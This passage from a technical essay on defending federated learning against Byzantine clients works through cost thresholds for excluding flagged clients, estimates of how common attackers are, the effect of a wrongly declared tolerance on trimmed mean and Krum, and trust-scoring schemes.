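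Both costs are smaller for an exclusion that the server can reverse. Leaving out one update loses one round of data, while permanent removal loses all later rounds and may damage the client's standing. If the two mistakes are equally costly for a single round, the threshold for dropping an update is 50%, even if the threshold for permanent removal is 90%. The server would then drop the current update from a client at 88% but keep the client in the federation, where it could continue to test the client's updates. This difference in costs is a reason to use the graded responses described earlier. However, the server has to add up the costs of repeated temporary exclusions, which together can lose as much data as permanent removal.

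The ratio may also differ between clients. Losing one of fifty similar clinics does little harm, but losing the only hospital that treats a rare disease may leave the model unable to recognise it. Excluding the clients that a test flags most often may therefore do the most harm. A single threshold for all clients does not account for this, but a more lenient threshold for unusual clients would give attackers a reason to look unusual.

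### How common attackers are

The starting odds depend on how many clients are attackers, and researchers disagree about this by several orders of magnitude. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) found that earlier studies of accuracy-reducing attacks usually assumed 20% to 50% of clients were compromised. For an app with a billion users, like Google's keyboard, 25% would mean 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy devices at about $25 each, or rent or build a large network of hacked phones, then avoid detection and keep its software compatible with a frequently changing app.

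Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for attackers to control at most 0.1% of phones if they can only falsify the phones' data, and at most 0.01% if they control the phones' updates. They regard attacks on updates as unlikely in federations of companies or hospitals, where contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain the software. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, used 1% to 10% as a realistic range. Neither team counted actual attackers. Both based their figures on how difficult an attack would be, and Shejwalkar's team also drew on surveys and discussions with experts.

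The next table shows how the starting probability affects the number of consecutive flags needed to pass the 90% threshold.

| Share of attackers | Flags needed, if honest clients get flagged 10% of the time | Flags needed, if honest clients get flagged 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 10% | 3 | 16 |
| 1% | 4 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 32 |
| 0.01% | 6 | 40 |

A rough estimate of the share of attackers is enough if the test is good, because a tenfold error changes the number of flags needed before acting by only about one. With a poor test, the same error changes it by eight. Acting on a single flag is especially unwise when attackers are rare. If one client in a thousand is an attacker, more than 99% of flagged clients are honest, even when the test flags only 10% of honest clients.

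Even rare attackers can do serious damage. When Shejwalkar and colleagues tested plain averaging, attackers who controlled the updates of 0.01% of clients cut accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST and from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10. A ten-point loss would matter to most users, although the researchers describe plain averaging as highly robust. Simple defences worked much better. With 1% of clients compromised, attacks on the robust rules they tested, including a limit on update length, reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings.

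Chen, Zhao and colleagues also found that realistic conditions weaken some attacks. They tested backdoors with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and gave the clients uneven data and unreliable connections. Some attacks that had looked strong under ideal conditions became erratic or visibly damaged the model, though others still worked. Of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed, only three listed a robust aggregation rule.

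These estimates leave out accidental faults, which could be much more common than attacks, especially among hospitals. Including faults would raise the estimated probability that a flagged client is Byzantine, but it would also change the best response, because a hospital can repair a faulty scanner.

### The price of a wrong declared tolerance

Rules such as the trimmed mean and Krum never calculate a probability for each client, but the server must still guess how many attackers there are. Chen, Zhang and Huang analysed what happens when this guess, the declared tolerance f̂, differs from the true number f.

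If f̂ is at least f, any rule that meets the (f̂, κ)-robustness standard has a coefficient against the f real attackers of at least

κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

With 20 clients and two attackers, the minimum rises with the declared tolerance:

| Declared tolerance f̂ | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum κ | 0.125 | 0.286 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

To see why, suppose that 12 clients send 0 and eight send 10. A server that allows for eight attackers must output 0, because the 12 clients that sent 0 might be all the honest ones. But if there are only two attackers and both sent 0, the honest clients are ten that sent 0 and the eight that sent 10. Their average is 4.44 and their variance is 24.7, so the squared error of outputting 0 is 19.8, or 0.8 times the variance.

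Chen, Zhang and Huang proved that applying nearest-neighbour mixing before Krum comes within a factor of 84 of this minimum. They also showed that the excess error carries over to the trained model in proportion to how heterogeneous the clients' data are.

If f̂ is too low, the error may have no limit. If three attackers all send 1,000 and the server trims only two values from each end, one attacker's value stays among the 16 that the server averages and adds 62.5 to the result. Chen, Zhang and Huang proved that training can diverge in such cases. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians are exceptions because they do not use a declared tolerance.

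The trimmed mean was tested on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and either no attackers or four that sent random noise. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Declared tolerance | Very uneven data, no attackers | Very uneven data, four attackers | Nearly even data, no attackers | Nearly even data, four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 10.0% | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 11.5% | 78.3% | 25.7% |
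| 4 | 48.5% | 54.6% | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 77.9% | 74.0% |

Declaring one attacker too few almost destroyed the model, while declaring too many reduced accuracy slightly on nearly even data and greatly on very uneven data. With uneven data and a declared tolerance of four, the model was more accurate with four attackers than with none, probably because the server trimmed the attackers' values instead of honest ones, much as Multi-Krum did on the skin images.

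The choice of f̂ therefore also depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Suppose there are either no attackers or four, and the goal is the highest average accuracy. The server should then set f̂ to four if the probability of an attack is above about 3% on nearly even data, or above 28% on very uneven data. These thresholds assume that a failed run is no worse than its accuracy suggests. They should be higher if the failure would be detected and training restarted, and much lower if patients might receive diagnoses from the failed model.

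### Fixed weights in existing systems

Most systems that keep a record of each client combine past and current evidence with a fixed formula. Janardhan and colleagues, for example, give 70% of the weight to previous trust and 30% to the latest score. These weights stay the same however informative the latest result is. In a simple version that scores a clean round as 1 and a flagged round as 0, three flags in a row reduce any client's score from 0.9 to 0.31. Under Bayes' rule, the same three flags multiply the odds that a client is malicious by 512 if its honest updates would look typical, but by only 2.4 if they would look atypical.

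Muñoz-González and colleagues come closer to the cost rule, since AFA blocks a client when a calculated probability exceeds 95%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Under the cost rule, this threshold would mean that blocking an honest client is 19 times as bad as keeping an attacker. But AFA's probability concerns how often the client's updates fail the test, not whether the client is malicious.

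Fixed weights have one advantage over the simplest form of Bayes' rule, which is that they don't assume clients never change. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a server that checks both a client's whole record and its latest ten rounds, and rarely selects a client that does badly on either. *DROP* (2025) describes a server that adds up penalties for each client but never lets the total fall below zero, so an attacker cannot build up credit through good behaviour.

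The cost rule can achieve the same effect by including the chance that an honest client turns malicious. If the server sets this chance at 1% per round, a client's estimated probability of being malicious can never start a round below 1%, and four consecutive flags are enough to exclude even a client with a perfect record. This works like a forgetting factor, but it follows from an explicit assumption that can be checked. However, a long good record also protects honest clients less. A typical honest client would get three flags in a row about once every 1,100 rounds, and four in a row about once every 11,000.

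### Which inputs a server can estimate

A server can measure the average false identification rate if it has updates that it knows are honest. *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (2026) reports that a system with 12 simulated vendors wrongly quarantined 2.6% of normal update requests, just below its target of 3.0%. But this rate is pooled across vendors, so if they were equally active, one vendor's rate could be as high as 31%.

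Rates for individual clients are harder to measure. If a client's true flag rate is 60%, an estimate from 20 independent rounds has a standard error of 11 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 60% reliably from 80%. With 100 rounds, the standard error falls to 5 points. The operator also needs to know that the client was honest during these rounds. Otherwise, an attacker could send odd but harmless updates at first so that the server later discounts flags on its harmful ones. A consortium could supervise trial runs at each hospital, but no one can do this for millions of phones.

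The server can estimate the value of a client's data by training the model with and without it, though this requires extra training runs. It can estimate the damage from known attacks by simulating them. But the server cannot calculate how to weigh harm to a hospital's reputation against a percentage point of accuracy, so the participants have to agree on that, preferably before anyone knows which hospital the test will flag.

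The detection rate is the least reliable input, because attackers can influence it through their choice of attack, as PoCQ's results showed. If a server assumes a rate of 80% when the true rate is zero, it divides the odds that a client is malicious by 4.5 after every round in which the client isn't flagged. Attackers, who are never flagged, would then appear honest sooner than typical honest clients, who are still flagged in one round out of ten.
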